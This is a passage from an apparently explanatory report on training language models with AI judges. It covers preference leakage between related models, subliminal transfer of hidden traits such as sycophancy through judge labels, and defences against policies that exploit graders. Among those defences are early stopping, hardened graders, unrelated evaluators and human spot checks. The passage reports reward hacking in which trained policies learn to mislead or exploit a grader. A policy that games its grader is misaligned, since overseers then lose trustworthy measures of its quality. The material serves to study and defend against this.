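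| Relationship between the model that supplied the data and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| One model learned from the other's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In these cases the smaller model learned from text the large model wrote. When it learned only from the large model's preferences between other models' responses, using DPO, the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. This second setup is closer to reward-model distillation and direct AI feedback, where the labeler judges responses but does not write them. The drop suggests that a model picks up much less of another model's taste from its judgements than from its writing, though a long reinforcement learning run provides far more judgements to learn from than this test did.

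When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own student's responses, they did about as well as guessing, so they were not favouring their students deliberately. The responses do differ recognisably, since a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the responses to remove their style reduced the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and larger on writing and other open-ended tasks, which most need an AI judge.

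The results for Zhou's reward models and Xie's classifier share this weakness, since GPT-4o was both teacher and grader.

A judge can also pass on a preference through judgements unrelated to it. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) shows that a biased judge can pass a trait to a neutral model solely through its choices between responses, the kind of data a distilled reward model learns from. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same effect with direct scoring. A policy writes invented syllables or numbers, and a judge with a hidden preference for one animal scores them. Training on those scores with GRPO moves the policy's own preference towards that animal, compared with a run whose judge prefers a different one.

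The explanation is statistical. Suppose a version of the policy with a preference for owls would write certain strings slightly more often, and the judge with the same preference scores those strings slightly higher. Rewarding them then moves the policy towards that version, even though none of the strings mentions an owl. In this experiment, 96% to 99.6% of the judges' effect on the policy was common to all of them, so the part specific to each judge's preferred animal was small.

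Choosing a policy from a different family than the labeler does not guarantee protection. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), preference data selected to carry a trait such as sycophancy increased that trait in four models unrelated to the one used for the selection. Ordinary labels probably have weaker effects because they are not selected to carry a trait.

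### Stopping in time and checking the result

Early stopping is the simplest remedy for copying errors. It needs a measure other than the reward, because the reward keeps rising after quality peaks. In the distilled route, the labeler can provide one. Grading 1,000 responses every 100 steps takes 12,000 judgements over a 1,200-step run, about 1% of what direct scoring would need with a batch of 1,024. This check would have shown the decline in Liu's score-only runs, but it would have missed the failure in the high-effort reasoning runs, where the only visible sign was a sudden acceleration after hundreds of slow steps. A developer who sees a jump like that should read some responses before treating it as progress.

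Fresh labels help with the same kind of error. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model in $k$ rounds instead of one adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold reward. This gain is also measured in gold reward, so it doesn't correct the labeler's own mistakes.

To reduce those mistakes, developers can train the judge to resist exploitation. In early experiments for *AdvancedIF* (2025), policies exploited a grader. The researchers trained a dedicated grader, which raised agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 (measured by F1, which balances missed and false detections), and added two criteria to every rubric for checking whether a response is trying to mislead the grader. They report that these changes fully solved the problem in their experiments. Liu's failure to fix gpt-oss-120b with a better prompt suggests that added instructions alone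 may not stop a policy that has trained for longer from exploiting the grader. Researchers can study such defences with the method in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which plants a known bias in a grader so they can check when a policy starts to exploit it and whether a detector catches this.

An evaluator unrelated to the labeler can reveal errors that related models share with it. Liu's policies succeeded on Arena-Hard, which used a different judge, format and prompts, but OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so the result leaves open whether the strategy would also have fooled another developer's model. Where only a related judge is available, its bias can be partly corrected. On pairs that people had already judged, Li and colleagues reduced a measure of GPT-4's bias towards its students from 17.8 to 7.3 by adjusting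 its scores with a separate set of examples. Instructions in the prompt did not reduce the bias.

People remain the most reliable check on blatant exploitation, and they don't need to read many responses. If 5% of a policy's responses contain a trick, a person who reads 60 at random has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and Liu's policy used its strategy far more often than that. Reading individual responses is much less likely to reveal an inherited preference for a tone or format, because each response looks reasonable by itself. Detecting such a preference takes blind comparisons, in which people choose between responses from the trained policy and its starting point without knowing which wrote which, as they did in Lee's experiments.
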